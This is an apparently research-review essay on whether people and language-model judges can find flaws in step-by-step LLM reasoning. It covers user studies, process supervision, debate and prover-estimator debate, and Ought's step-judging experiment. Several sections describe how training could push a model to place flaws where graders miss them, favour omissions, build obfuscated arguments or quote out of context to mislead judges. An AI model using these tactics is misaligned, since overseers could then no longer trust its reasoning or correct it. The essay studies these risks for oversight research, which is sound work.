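It is clearer what counts as an error in arithmetic and logic puzzles than in moral arguments, where readers can reasonably disagree about whether a step is missing. Researchers can therefore ask people to point to the errors in puzzle solutions. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, did this with 50 students, using solutions that GPT-5 laid out in six ways, each from a different prompting method. One method produced a direct answer with little explanation, another produced plain step-by-step text, and a third sampled several solutions and took a majority vote. The other three produced, respectively, a plan followed by its execution, a series of smaller subproblems, and a general template applied to the case at hand.

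In the error-finding task, each student saw one problem in all six layouts, in random order. Some of the six solutions contained a planted error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Students selected the step they thought was wrong, said there was no error, or said they could not tell.

| Layout | Voted most helpful overall | Flawed solutions in which students suspected an error | Chose the right step, if they chose one | False alarms |
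|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Plain steps | 22% | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Several sampled solutions | 0% | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Plan | 26% | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Subproblems | 22% | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Template | 14% | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

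Students suspected an error in at least 92% of the flawed solutions in every layout, a much higher rate than the crowd workers reached with moral arguments. This is probably partly because they saw the same problem six times, so a correct version could expose the mistake in a flawed one, as a reference solution would. The problems were also easy. Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 solved correctly with all six methods, and the solutions averaged fewer than four steps. None of the errors they planted were omissions.

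The layouts differed much more in whether students could find the faulty step. The percentages in the table exclude students who missed the error or suspected one without choosing a step. Out of all the flawed solutions, students located the error in 88% of those in plain steps, 73% of those divided into subproblems and 50% of those with a plan. This may be because a solution with a plan describes an operation in one place and carries it out in another, so a reader who senses an error could attribute it to either place.

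Students often found the faulty line without correctly naming the type of error. Of the 21 who found it in plain steps, 10 named the type correctly, compared with none of the 12 who found it in steps with a plan. The second result is so extreme that the way the researchers classified those errors may partly explain it. Step labels like those in PRM800K record only that a step is wrong, so they would not show whether a grader understood the mistake.

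The false alarm rates are much less certain than the percentages make them look, because the results for plain steps and a plan differ by only three verdicts. The difference in locating errors, 21 of 22 against 12 of 21, is harder to attribute to chance. But it comes from only six flawed solutions in each of those two layouts, and one or two confusing examples could account for much of it.

Lim and colleagues emphasise that students preferred layouts that did not help them most. The plan won the overall vote, but only with 13 votes to 11 each for plain steps and subproblems. When asked which layout made incorrect steps easiest to detect, 16 students chose plain steps and only 6 chose the plan, so they had some sense of what helped them. They judged subproblems less well. That layout got the most votes for making errors easy to locate and for encouraging critical evaluation, but it had the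 highest false alarm rate, and students located errors in plain steps at least as well.

Extra structure did not help students identify which steps mattered, either. In another task, they chose the step most important to the final answer. Their agreement was 0.30 for plain steps, 0.26 for a plan, 0.19 for subproblems and 0.11 for a template, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A grader with little time can't focus on the crucial step if the layout doesn't make it easy to recognise.

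### The same steps, displayed differently

In an earlier study, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates solutions to GSM8K word problems. Each student saw the reasoning either as ordinary text or in one of three interactive formats. Ordinary text produced the worst results.

The interactive displays showed the problem and a summary of its key numbers beside the solution, and gave each variable its own colour throughout. One showed the text a step at a time, another turned the steps into simplified code, and a third drew them as a graph linking each value to the values it came from. Students judged ten solutions of four to seven steps each, with no time limit, and identified the faulty step when they thought there was one.

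| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, though the students did not know this. The accuracy figures are therefore hard to interpret, because a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any group, and a display that only made students more suspicious would also have raised their scores. With plain text, the false positive rate (the share of wrong solutions that students accepted) could have been between 18 and 29%, depending on how many students accepted the one correct solution. With the graph, it could have been between 5 and 16%.

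How often people located the faulty step is better evidence that the displays helped, because suspicion alone isn't enough to find a mistake. People located the faulty step more often with each of the three interactive displays than with plain text, and the differences were statistically significant.

The time savings are doubtful. Average times differ by less than 7 seconds, while the standard deviation within each group was 36 to 41 seconds, and no two displays differed significantly in time. Zhou and colleagues report a significant overall difference in time, but they print the same test statistic for accuracy, locating the error and time. Three different outcomes are very unlikely to produce identical values, so at least some are probably copying mistakes.

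The solutions contained nine kinds of error, including wrong calculations, wrong units, contradictions, invented facts and missing steps. Zhou and colleagues found no significant differences between the displays for any one kind. Each student saw only one example of each kind, and there were about 31 students per display, so the study could have missed small or moderate effects. It doesn't show whether a graph helps people notice a missing step, although a graph might be most useful there because it shows how the steps connect.

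Lim and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues changed different things, which may explain why their results for plain text seem to conflict. Lim and colleagues had the model reason in a different way for each layout, so students had to read a plan or a template as well as the calculation. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and made each value easier to trace back to the problem. A plausible reading of both studies is that people check steps better when they can easily compare each one with its inputs, and that extra explanatory structure doesn't achieve this by itself. Showing one step at a time doesn't seem essential, since the code display showed all the steps together and did about as well as the interactive text.

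In this study, students who used the graph were the most satisfied and the most accurate. But each student rated only the display they had used, so nobody chose between displays. Only a test with known errors can show whether people who like a layout also check it well.

### Longer reasoning and a model's own errors

A solution of four to seven steps is short for current reasoning models, which often write more than a hundred. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built a tool called ReasonDiag to help people look for errors that models had made in reasoning of this greater length.

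ReasonDiag treats each sentence as a step and uses a language model to identify the earlier steps each one depends on. It checks factual claims against web search results. For logical steps, it translates the premises and conclusion into formal constraints and runs a program that tests whether the conclusion follows. It then draws the steps as a diagram, with suspected errors in red and lines showing which later steps rely on them.

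A step fails the logical test whenever it depends on an unstated assumption, so the test can catch omissions that a reader would miss. It also produces many false alarms. On 13 pieces of reasoning that annotators had labelled sentence by sentence, ReasonDiag caught 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. GPT-5, prompted for a yes-or-no judgement on each sentence, caught 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct. Many of ReasonDiag's false alarms occurred because it wrongly flagged an early step and then also flagged steps that relied on it. People still had to decide which warnings to believe.

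Sixteen people from a local university used the tool on two examples in sessions of about 50 minutes. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave it an average of 6.25 for helping them locate wrong steps. The study had no comparison group, and the evidence for preferring the tool to plain text comes from ratings like these, not from measured accuracy or time. Participants could diagnose a plain factual error immediately when they had the search evidence in front of them. Subtle logical errors took longer and sometimes required knowledge of the subject. One participant said that even after the tool had pointed to a faulty step, working out the cause took a "fair amount of reasoning".

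One example asked how many at bats the New York Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had that season. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 gave some statistics with the qualification "but I'm not sure", then later repeated them as established facts without having found new evidence. A participant noticed this by following the links between steps. A grader who saw only the later step would not have known about the earlier doubt.

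The same participant found a natural omission. The model had collected facts about another candidate, Roy White, then moved on without comparing him with the other players. The argument would fail even if every sentence in that part of the reasoning were true. The participant found the gap because the diagram showed a group of apparently important steps with no connection to the final answer.

Ordinary users often can't read the full reasoning. According to Chen and colleagues, in March 2026 the chatbots of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only a summary of their models' reasoning. If a step is missing, the user can't tell whether the model skipped it or the summary left it out.

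### What training on these readers would favour

Nothing suggests that training had selected the errors in these four studies, planted or natural, for being hard to notice. The pass rates that Park and colleagues measured for moral arguments give some idea of what such selection would do. Suppose a third of a model's wrong arguments contain an omission, a third a contradiction and a third an invented detail, and in each round of training the model produces each kind in proportion to how many of that kind readers passed in the previous round. Omissions would make up 48% of the wrong arguments after one round and 92% after five. By then, readers would pass 58% of wrong arguments, up from 42%, even though they checked as carefully as before.

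These numbers only illustrate the direction of the change, because actual training works through a reward model and can also make the model right more often. Wen and colleagues observed a change in the same direction in question answering, where self-contradicting arguments became rarer after RLHF.

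## Do more steps give a wrong argument fewer places to hide, or more?

The crowd workers in Park and colleagues' study gave one verdict on each argument and passed 61% of those with a missing premise. Marking every sentence might have forced them to look at the weak part, or it might have given them more chances to approve a mistake.

### The two cases

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought, sets out the case for grading steps. Ought wanted AI to help with questions such as the long-term effects of a policy, where nobody can wait for the outcome and use it as a training signal. People then have to base their trust in an answer on how it was reached. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

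Breaking a question into parts also makes each judgment smaller. To find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, Ought suggests checking whether each published study had participants who resembled that person, was a randomised trial and had an acceptable risk of bias. People can answer these questions without knowing whether the supplements work. Someone who hopes they work also has less reason to misjudge whether a trial was randomised than to misjudge the final answer.

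Step grades also show where an argument went wrong. In the ball problem, a grade on the final answer counts against all five lines, although the first three are sound. A step grade counts only against the line that miscounts the ways to match. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* calls this precise supervision.

A step grade measures a person's approval, so it has the same weakness Ought finds in outcome measures, which don't fully distinguish "things seem good" from "things are good". For business decisions, where results come late, Ought's essay proposes imitating actions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand. The supervisor would have AI tools for checking those actions but could still be wrong.

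Graders can also miss how the steps fit together. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which two people argued for opposite answers to a physics question and a third person judged them. A dishonest debater could make claims that were all correct but together gave a false impression. The opponent had to contest a single claim, and had no false one to choose. To fix this, the researchers added a question to each round about which answer the claims supported when taken together. A step grader would need a similar question about the whole argument.

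Grading many steps is also tiring. The studies of readers described so far used too little text to measure fatigue, but people can be inattentive even on short tasks. Barnes and Christiano found that judges hired online often paid too little attention or reasoned poorly, so they began accepting only people who correctly answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test.

Finally, a model can earn reward for each plausible sentence on the way to a wrong conclusion, including the flawed sentence if it is plausible too.

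### One flaw in ten steps

The weakest-link rule accepts an argument only if the grader accepts every step. Suppose an argument has *n* steps, and the grader rejects a sound step with probability *f*, the false alarm rate per step. A wrong argument contains one flawed step, which the grader misses with probability *m*. If the grader's judgments are independent, the chances of passing are

correct argument: (1 − f)ⁿ

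flawed argument: m(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹

The numbers here and in the extensions below are illustrative, not measured. If the grader rejects a sound step 5% of the time (*f* = 0.05) and accepts a flawed step 30% of the time (*m* = 0.3), it accepts 60% of correct ten-step arguments and 19% of those with one flawed step. If half the arguments are correct, 76% of the ones it accepts are correct.

Under these assumptions that share does not depend on the number of steps. Dividing the first chance by the sum of the two gives

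share of accepted arguments that are right = (1 − f) / (1 − f + m)

and *n* has dropped out. Extra sound steps cause the grader to reject correct and flawed arguments at the same rate. With 50 steps, the grader accepts only 8% of correct arguments and 2% of flawed ones, but 76% of the accepted arguments are still right.

A developer probably won't tolerate a grader who rejects 92% of correct arguments. To accept 60% of them at this length, the grader would have to object to only about 1% of sound steps. A grader who objects that rarely will probably also miss more flaws. If this raises *m*, the chance of missing the flaw, to 0.6, then 62% of accepted arguments are right. Long arguments can therefore do harm by making graders more lenient, even if they don't disguise the flaw.

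The formula can understate how well step grading works, because a wrong argument may contain several flaws. If two of ten steps were flawed and graders missed each flaw independently 30% of the time, only 6% of wrong arguments would pass. But a single mistake is often enough to make an argument wrong, as in the ball problem.

The weakest-link rule also protects less well if training rewards each step separately. In the ten-step example, the flawed step passes 30% of the time, but the whole argument passes only 19% of the time, because the grader sometimes accepts the flawed step and wrongly flags a correct one. If each accepted step earns its own reward, the flawed step is still rewarded in those cases.

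### Letting the model adapt to both graders

Suppose training moves the flaw to a place where the step grader misses it 60% of the time, for example by replacing a contradiction with an omission. Then the share of accepted arguments that are right falls from 76% to 61%. A whole-answer grader who accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones would do about as well, at 62%.

That comparison is unfair because only the step grader grades the work of a model that has adapted. Training cut the share of flaws the step grader caught from 70% to 40%. If training cuts the whole-answer grader's catch rate in the same proportion, from 50% to 29%, that grader will accept 71% of wrong answers.

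| Illustrative grader | Correct arguments accepted | Wrong arguments accepted | Accepted arguments that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step grader, before training | 60% | 19% | 76% |
| Step grader, after training | 60% | 38% | 61% |
| Whole-answer grader, before training | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| Whole-answer grader, after training | 80% | 71% | 53% |

The step grader keeps an advantage here but also rejects twice as many correct arguments. It would lose the advantage only if training raised *m* above about 0.85.

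However, a step grader might well give training more to exploit. Suppose a grader's chance of missing a flaw varies from step to step, with every value between 0 and 0.6 equally likely. If the flaw falls at random, the grader misses it 30% of the time, however many steps there are. If training moves the flaw to the step where the grader is weakest, the average miss rate is 40% for an argument of two steps, 55% for ten and 59% for fifty. On these assumptions, extra steps make a flaw harder to catch only when training selects its position, and most of that effect comes from the first few steps.

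### The cost of never passing a bad step

A grader can always let fewer flaws through by rejecting more steps, at the risk of rejecting good ones. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) worked out how severe this trade-off can be for an automatic verifier that learns from its mistakes. They call accepting a bad step a soundness mistake and rejecting a good one a completeness mistake.

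In this model, the verifier starts with a set of candidate rules for checking steps, one of which always agrees with an expert. It checks arguments one at a time and marks the first step it classifies as faulty, if any. The expert then reveals the right answer, and the verifier discards every rule that gave a different one.

Suppose there are 1,024 possible rules, one of which is right. If the verifier follows the majority of the remaining rules, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most ten mistakes. But some of these may be soundness mistakes, in which it accepts a bad step. A verifier that must never do this can accept a step only when every remaining rule allows it. Each false alarm may then eliminate just one rule, so in the worst case the verifier raises 1,023 false alarms before only the right rule remains.

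Allowing a single soundness mistake can greatly reduce the total number of mistakes. In the hardest case that Balcan and colleagues construct, each rule rejects one argument and accepts all the others. A verifier allowed no soundness mistakes has to reject almost every argument once. If it is allowed one, it can accept everything until the expert points out the single bad argument, so it makes only one mistake in total. For other sets of 1,024 rules, their bound is at most 44 mistakes, counting both kinds.

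False alarms matter less if the model can try again. Suppose a model writes a correct next step half the time, and a verifier with the earlier rates (*f* = 0.05, *m* = 0.3) makes it retry until a step passes. Then 76% of accepted steps are correct, but the chance that ten in a row are correct is only 6%, compared with 0.1% without a verifier. If the verifier misses only 1% of bad steps, the chance of ten correct steps rises to 90%. Retrying can make up for good steps the verifier rejects, but not for bad steps it accepts. Balcan and colleagues prove that soundness mistakes determine how often their combined system produces wrong reasoning.

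They also show why a verifier should learn from the consequences of its own decisions. They imagine a model that responds to a wrongful rejection by proposing a bad step it would almost never write otherwise. Recordings of an expert at work would not include this step, because the expert never wrongly rejects anything, so a verifier trained on those recordings could accept it. Likewise, testing a grader on planted and natural errors may not show how it will handle errors that arise in response to its own grading.

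The theory is about learned verifiers, not people. It assumes that a step's correctness can be checked from the problem and the earlier steps, that one of the candidate rules is perfect, and that an expert corrects each mistake. But on a hard open question, a human grader may never find out which of their decisions were wrong.

### When judgments are not independent

How much a second grader helps depends on whether the two graders miss the same flaws. Suppose two people check the ten-step argument and reject it if either objects to any step. If they miss flaws independently, both miss the flaw 9% of the time, and 91% of accepted arguments are right. If they miss exactly the same flaws, they still miss it 30% of the time. If their false alarms remain independent in that case, they also reject more correct arguments than one grader would, so 75% of accepted arguments are right, slightly less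 than with one grader.

One person's judgments can also depend on one another. Park and colleagues found that people who liked a verdict reported fewer errors in both clean and flawed reasoning. Suppose half the graders are lenient (*f* = 0.01, *m* = 0.5) and half are strict (*f* = 0.09, *m* = 0.1), so the averages are still 0.05 and 0.3. The share of accepted ten-step arguments that are right is then 72%, down from 76% when every grader has the average rates. For 50-step arguments it is 67%. Length does lower the share with this mix of graders, because strict graders accept almost no 50-step arguments and nearly all the accepted ones come from lenient graders.

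Small doubts about individual steps also add up. If ten steps are independent and each is 93% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only 48%. A grader who accepts any step that seems at least 90% likely will accept the whole argument, even though it is more likely than not to contain a false step.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities, as Lightman and colleagues did with their reward model's scores, reveals such thinly spread doubt, but only if the steps are independent. The argument with the same ten steps is 93% likely to hold if they are all true or all false together, and 30% likely if no two can be false at once. Multiplying gives the correct probability for the whole argument if the grader judges each step on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, but the grader must then remember those steps and understand how they bear on the current one.

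### Coherent text built on an early error

An early mistake can make the rest of an argument look better than it is, because later steps may follow correctly from it. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) give an example in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* about a woman in a music video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". A small model, Qwen3-8B, first placed the song on the wrong album, then built a consistent story that led to the wrong name. Weak language-model judges that read the story accepted the answer.

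The researchers had Qwen3-8B answer 500 factual questions, of which it got 23.2% right. Other language models judged each answer, first alone and then with the reasoning. Converting the reported results into shares of the wrong and right answers gives these rates:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer alone → with reasoning | Right answers rejected: answer alone → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
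| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The reasoning made the weakest of these judges accept most of the wrong answers. With the reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected more wrong answers, but also many more right ones. It may have rejected some of those right answers because the reasoning behind them was faulty. But Tu and colleagues found that when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, every judge, including the strong ones, became more likely to accept wrong answers.

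In another test on the same kind of question, they inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning. This lowered the share of answers that Qwen3-8B accepted from 91% to 61% when the statements came at the beginning, and to 86% when they came at the end. The original reasoning was still just as accurate, so Qwen3-8B was responding partly to how smoothly the text read.

These judges were language models that had to give one immediate verdict on the whole text. In Zhu and colleagues' study, language models that answered immediately relied on written justifications much more than students did. We therefore can't use these judges' results to estimate how often long reasoning misleads people who grade step by step. A person grading in order would reach the early error before reading the text built on it, which helps only if they catch the error.

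### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A long enough argument can be obfuscated, meaning that even someone who knows the conclusion is false can't say which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem while testing debate as a way to supervise AI. In debate, two AI systems (or, in their experiments, two people) argue for different answers and break disputed claims into smaller ones until a human judge can decide. The hope was that the judge would need to check only a small part of the argument, because an honest debater would point to the flaw.

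Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number so large that the debaters cannot factor it. The question is whether it has any prime factors, meaning factors other than the number itself. The honest debater uses a mathematical test to show that it does, and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
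2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

At least one claim must be false, but if the honest debater could reliably tell which one, they could factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise reply that the honest proof must contain an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number.

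A second example, from formal logic, shows how to hide a flaw in as many steps as one likes. To defend a false statement F, choose another statement A that is equally likely to be true or false, and make two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of the two claims is false. If A is true, it is the second, and if A is false, it is the first. Each claim can be split again in the same way using a new statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false. Someone who doesn't know whether the statements used for splitting are true would give each claim a 99.9% chance of being true, yet the conclusion is false.

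If one of an argument's 1,024 claims is flawed, a judge who checks 100 at random will find the flaw less than 10% of the time. Multiplying the claims' probabilities as if they were independent doesn't solve the problem, since it gives the false conclusion a 37% chance of being true. A step grader could check all 1,024 claims, but to accept 60% of correct arguments of that length, the grader could wrongly flag only about one sound step in 2,000.

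Barnes and Christiano say they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. In their general method, the debater chooses a claim that is probably true if the desired answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong, then argues that the claim supports the answer. After enough repetitions, the debater has either a true claim to defend or enough false ones to support the wrong answer. The discussion under their post indicates that they had not systematically asked other experts to find the flaws, so it is unclear how well hidden the flaws were.

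A judge who rejected all long, complicated arguments would also reject some honest ones. In two honest arguments from the same experiments, the debaters had reached about 30 claims before expanding half of the argument. To favour the honest side, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, a level the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

### Prover-estimator debate

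*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reject a wrong argument without finding its flaw. One AI system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, and can make each estimate conditional on the earlier claims. The prover must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. The process repeats with the chosen claim. A human judge checks whether the estimates are consistent with each other and rules on the last claim.

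In the formal logic example, the estimator can give A a probability of 50% and the second claim a probability of zero if A is true. Together these estimates correctly imply that F is false. A prover who doesn't know whether A is true can't reliably say whether the 50% is too high or too low. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a less technical account, explains that the prover's guesses are then no better than coin flips, so a lie earns close to nothing on average. The dishonest side now has to show that the estimator's doubts are misplaced, instead of leaving the honest side to find the flaw as in ordinary debate.

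Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that very small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. Otherwise, a dishonest estimator could make a true conclusion look false by shifting each estimate slightly.

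Independent evidence can provide this stability. If a conclusion holds whenever at least two of three independent pieces of evidence are sound, and each is 90% likely to be sound, then the conclusion is 97% likely to hold. If it needs all three, the likelihood falls to 73%, and every additional requirement lowers it further. Many step-by-step arguments need every step to be sound. Barnes said that the original version of the protocol did not solve the examples in her earlier post, and that its definition of stability ruled out proofs in which every step has to be correct. The protocol is designed to reject a correct argument if the prover cannot find a stable way to make it.

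The original main theorem also contained an error in its definition of stability, which three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected. According to the revised paper, from July 2026, the definition now limits the effect of changes in each claim's overall probability, whereas the faulty version used conditional probabilities. A correct argument can still lose if it is too sensitive to small changes.

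The guarantee also assumes that the estimator has access to roughly the same knowledge and methods as the prover. If the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator cannot find out, the guarantee doesn't apply. When evidence is supposed to make an argument stable, someone must also know that the pieces of evidence are independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how well human judges can tell. They present the protocol as a theoretical result that still needs a practical training method.

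The protocol also does not remove the human weaknesses that persuasive arguments exploit. In the comments on the less technical account, a reader asked what would happen if people consistently rated positive-sounding claims as more likely to be true. Irving replied that such systematic bias can make human judgments unsafe even before debate is applied to them. His example was using AI to do safety research, where people like to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work.

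## What happened when each judge saw only one step of an argument?

The error rates in those calculations were invented. In 2020 Ought tested step-by-step judging with people, in an experiment called *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. Each judge saw one step of an argument about a film review, without the review or the rest of the argument. Judges caught some false claims, but they disagreed so much that the results depended heavily on the rule for combining their answers.

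Ought hid so much from the judges because it was studying factored cognition, the idea that a group can do complex intellectual work even if each member knows only a small part of it. If this works, people could check arguments that are too long for any one of them to read. Ordinary step graders have an easier job. Those who labelled PRM800K, for example, could see the problem, the earlier steps and the correct final answer.

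### One argument in five steps

For each argument, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert who had also read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step.

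One of the false claims, in simplified form, was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. It rested on four subclaims:

1. The reviewer stresses the film's political view of Chinese history.
2. The reviewer stresses the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The reviewer describes the politically charged reception of the film.
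4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the Chinese ban.

An argument like this has five steps to judge. In four of them, a judge saw the supporting and rebuttal quotations for one subclaim and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. In the fifth, a judge saw the main claim, the four subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all four subclaims were true.

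Ought called this the depth-2 version of an argument, and these versions had an average of 4.2 steps. The depth-1 version had one step, in which quotations supported the main claim directly, without subclaims. The depth-0 version also had one step, but judges saw only the claim.

At least four people judged each step. To combine their estimates, the researchers chose a percentile and a threshold, and a step passed if its estimate at that percentile was above the threshold. Suppose four judges put the chance that a claim is true at 15%, 65%, 70% and 80%. The 25th percentile is 52.5%, so the step passes a threshold of 50%. The median is 67.5%, so the step fails a threshold of 75%. A low percentile lets the most sceptical judge fail a step almost alone. The 1st percentile here is 16.5%, so the step fails even a threshold of 23%.

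The whole argument passed only if every step did, which is the weakest-link rule.

### How well the judges did

The experts wrote arguments about 51 reviews, and 49 of these received enough judgments for the main analysis. The main claim was true for 24 of those and false for 25. The three versions together received 2,722 judgments, each with a written explanation.

Judges who saw only the claims could not tell which were true. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of the 51 right. So any success with the longer versions had to come from the evidence.

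Ought reports precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall, the share of true claims that judges accept. It cared most about precision because it wanted few false claims to pass. These are its best results for each version:

| Version | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only (depth 0) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
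| Claim and quotations (depth 1) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations (depth 2) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 |

(The counts in the first two rows add up to 51 arguments, although the analysis was supposed to cover only 49.)

At depth 2, the false positive rate was only 4%, but the false alarm rate was 58%, so anyone relying on these judges would have rejected more than half of the true claims.

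The researchers also chose the percentile and threshold for each version after seeing the data, to accept the most true claims while keeping precision above 0.80. This can inflate precision. In the first row, judges who had no evidence and could not tell true claims from false ones still achieved perfect precision, because a very strict setting happened to accept only two claims, both true. The precision of 0.91 at depth 2 is therefore less impressive than it looks. The rise in recall from 0.08 to 0.42 is better evidence that the arguments helped, though choosing the settings afterwards probably inflated that too.

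Other settings gave much worse results at depth 2. The counts here follow from the reported rates:

| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 9 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 25th | 50% | 12 of 24 | 8 of 25 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 50th | 75% | 6 of 24 | 4 of 25 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Accepting every claim would have given a precision of 0.49, so 0.60 is a small improvement, and with so few arguments it could easily be luck.

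Both of the successful depth-2 settings used the 1st percentile. Each depth-2 argument received about 32 judgments, and one very low estimate on any step was usually enough to reject it. This worked because most judges were too generous, while a sceptical minority noticed problems that the majority missed. For most steps the average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert considered the claim false. But under such a rule every additional judge is another chance of rejection, and the number of judges varied from step to step, so some arguments may have failed partly because more people judged them.

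More arguments for false claims than for true claims contained a step that looked very weak. In nine arguments for false claims and one for a true claim, the 25th percentile of judges' estimates for at least one step was below 25%. The other 16 of the 25 false claims had no step that judges found so implausible.

### Why false claims got through

To study the mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It lists nine false claims that passed at this setting, although its precision figure of 0.60 fits eight. In eight of the nine, judges didn't notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. Individual steps were too complex in eight, and seven arguments had both problems. Ambiguous or figurative quotations contributed to three failures, and poorly chosen rebuttals to two. In three cases, the main claim was not clearly false, so the judges may have made fewer mistakes than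 were counted.

The argument about the banned film shows how a judge can overlook missing evidence. The reviewer was excited that the film was spreading, but because of its artistic treatment of history. Nothing in the four subclaims shows that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular, but three of them mention politics, so a reader easily assumes the connection. The faulty step is the one from the subclaims to the main claim, and the judges who saw that step had all the text they needed to notice the gap.

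The second expert couldn't point out to the judges what the argument lacked, because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review. A quotation can contradict a statement, but it can't easily show that something is missing from an argument.

Hiding the rest of the argument doesn't explain this failure. The crowd workers in Park and colleagues' study saw whole arguments and still missed most omissions.

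In another argument, the judges lacked information they needed. To support the claim that a film features a group of high-school activists, the expert quoted the phrases "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats" from a review. Both phrases could describe teenagers, but the reviewer was describing immature people in their twenties. Other parts of the review make this clear, for example by mentioning that one of them is a college graduate.

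For claims of this kind, Ought estimates that the quotation alone makes the claim more than 60% likely, while the whole review makes it less than 10% likely. A judge who saw only the quotation and answered 60% would have assessed that evidence correctly and still passed a false claim. The second expert had about 200 characters for a rebuttal, but the clues were scattered through a review that could be 5,000 characters long. The judges needed to see more of the review, or a rebuttal that could summarise it, and being more careful would not have solved this problem.

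A model trained against such judges could exploit this without inventing anything, just by finding phrases that suggest the wrong conclusion out of context. Wen and colleagues' RLHF-trained model did something similar with the story about the Belphins, even though its evaluators could read the whole passage.

### Why true claims failed

At the same setting, judges rejected 12 of the 24 true claims. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to eight of these rejections. For instance, some claims were ambiguous, and some subclaims were more specific than the argument required.

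In six cases, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous for a small argument. One review describes how a woman called Ruth puts up with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver whose truck belches smoke, and a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her new book. No single sentence in this description reveals much about whether the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. An expert can't easily support "the reviewer likes the film" with a few short quotations from it.

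This could make step grading unfair to honest arguments as well as lenient towards misleading ones. A true conclusion may rest on many small pieces of weak evidence, while a false one may have a single quotation that looks decisive. Training that rewards steps for looking strong on their own could then favour the false conclusion. The experiment doesn't test this, but it includes both kinds of argument.

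Ought suggested simpler steps, larger arguments and rebuttals that make claims of their own, but had not tried these changes.

### What the experiment leaves open

No group of judges saw a whole argument at once, so it is unclear whether judging step by step worked better or worse than showing one person all the subclaims and quotations would have. The depth-0 judges had no evidence, so if judges who saw one step did better than them, that shows only that evidence helps.

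The experiment doesn't show that dividing an argument further helped, either. At depth 2's best setting, judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than at depth 1. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because depth-2 judges who assessed the main claim could see up to 600 characters of subclaims and rebuttals, while depth-1 judges saw at most 400 characters of quotations.

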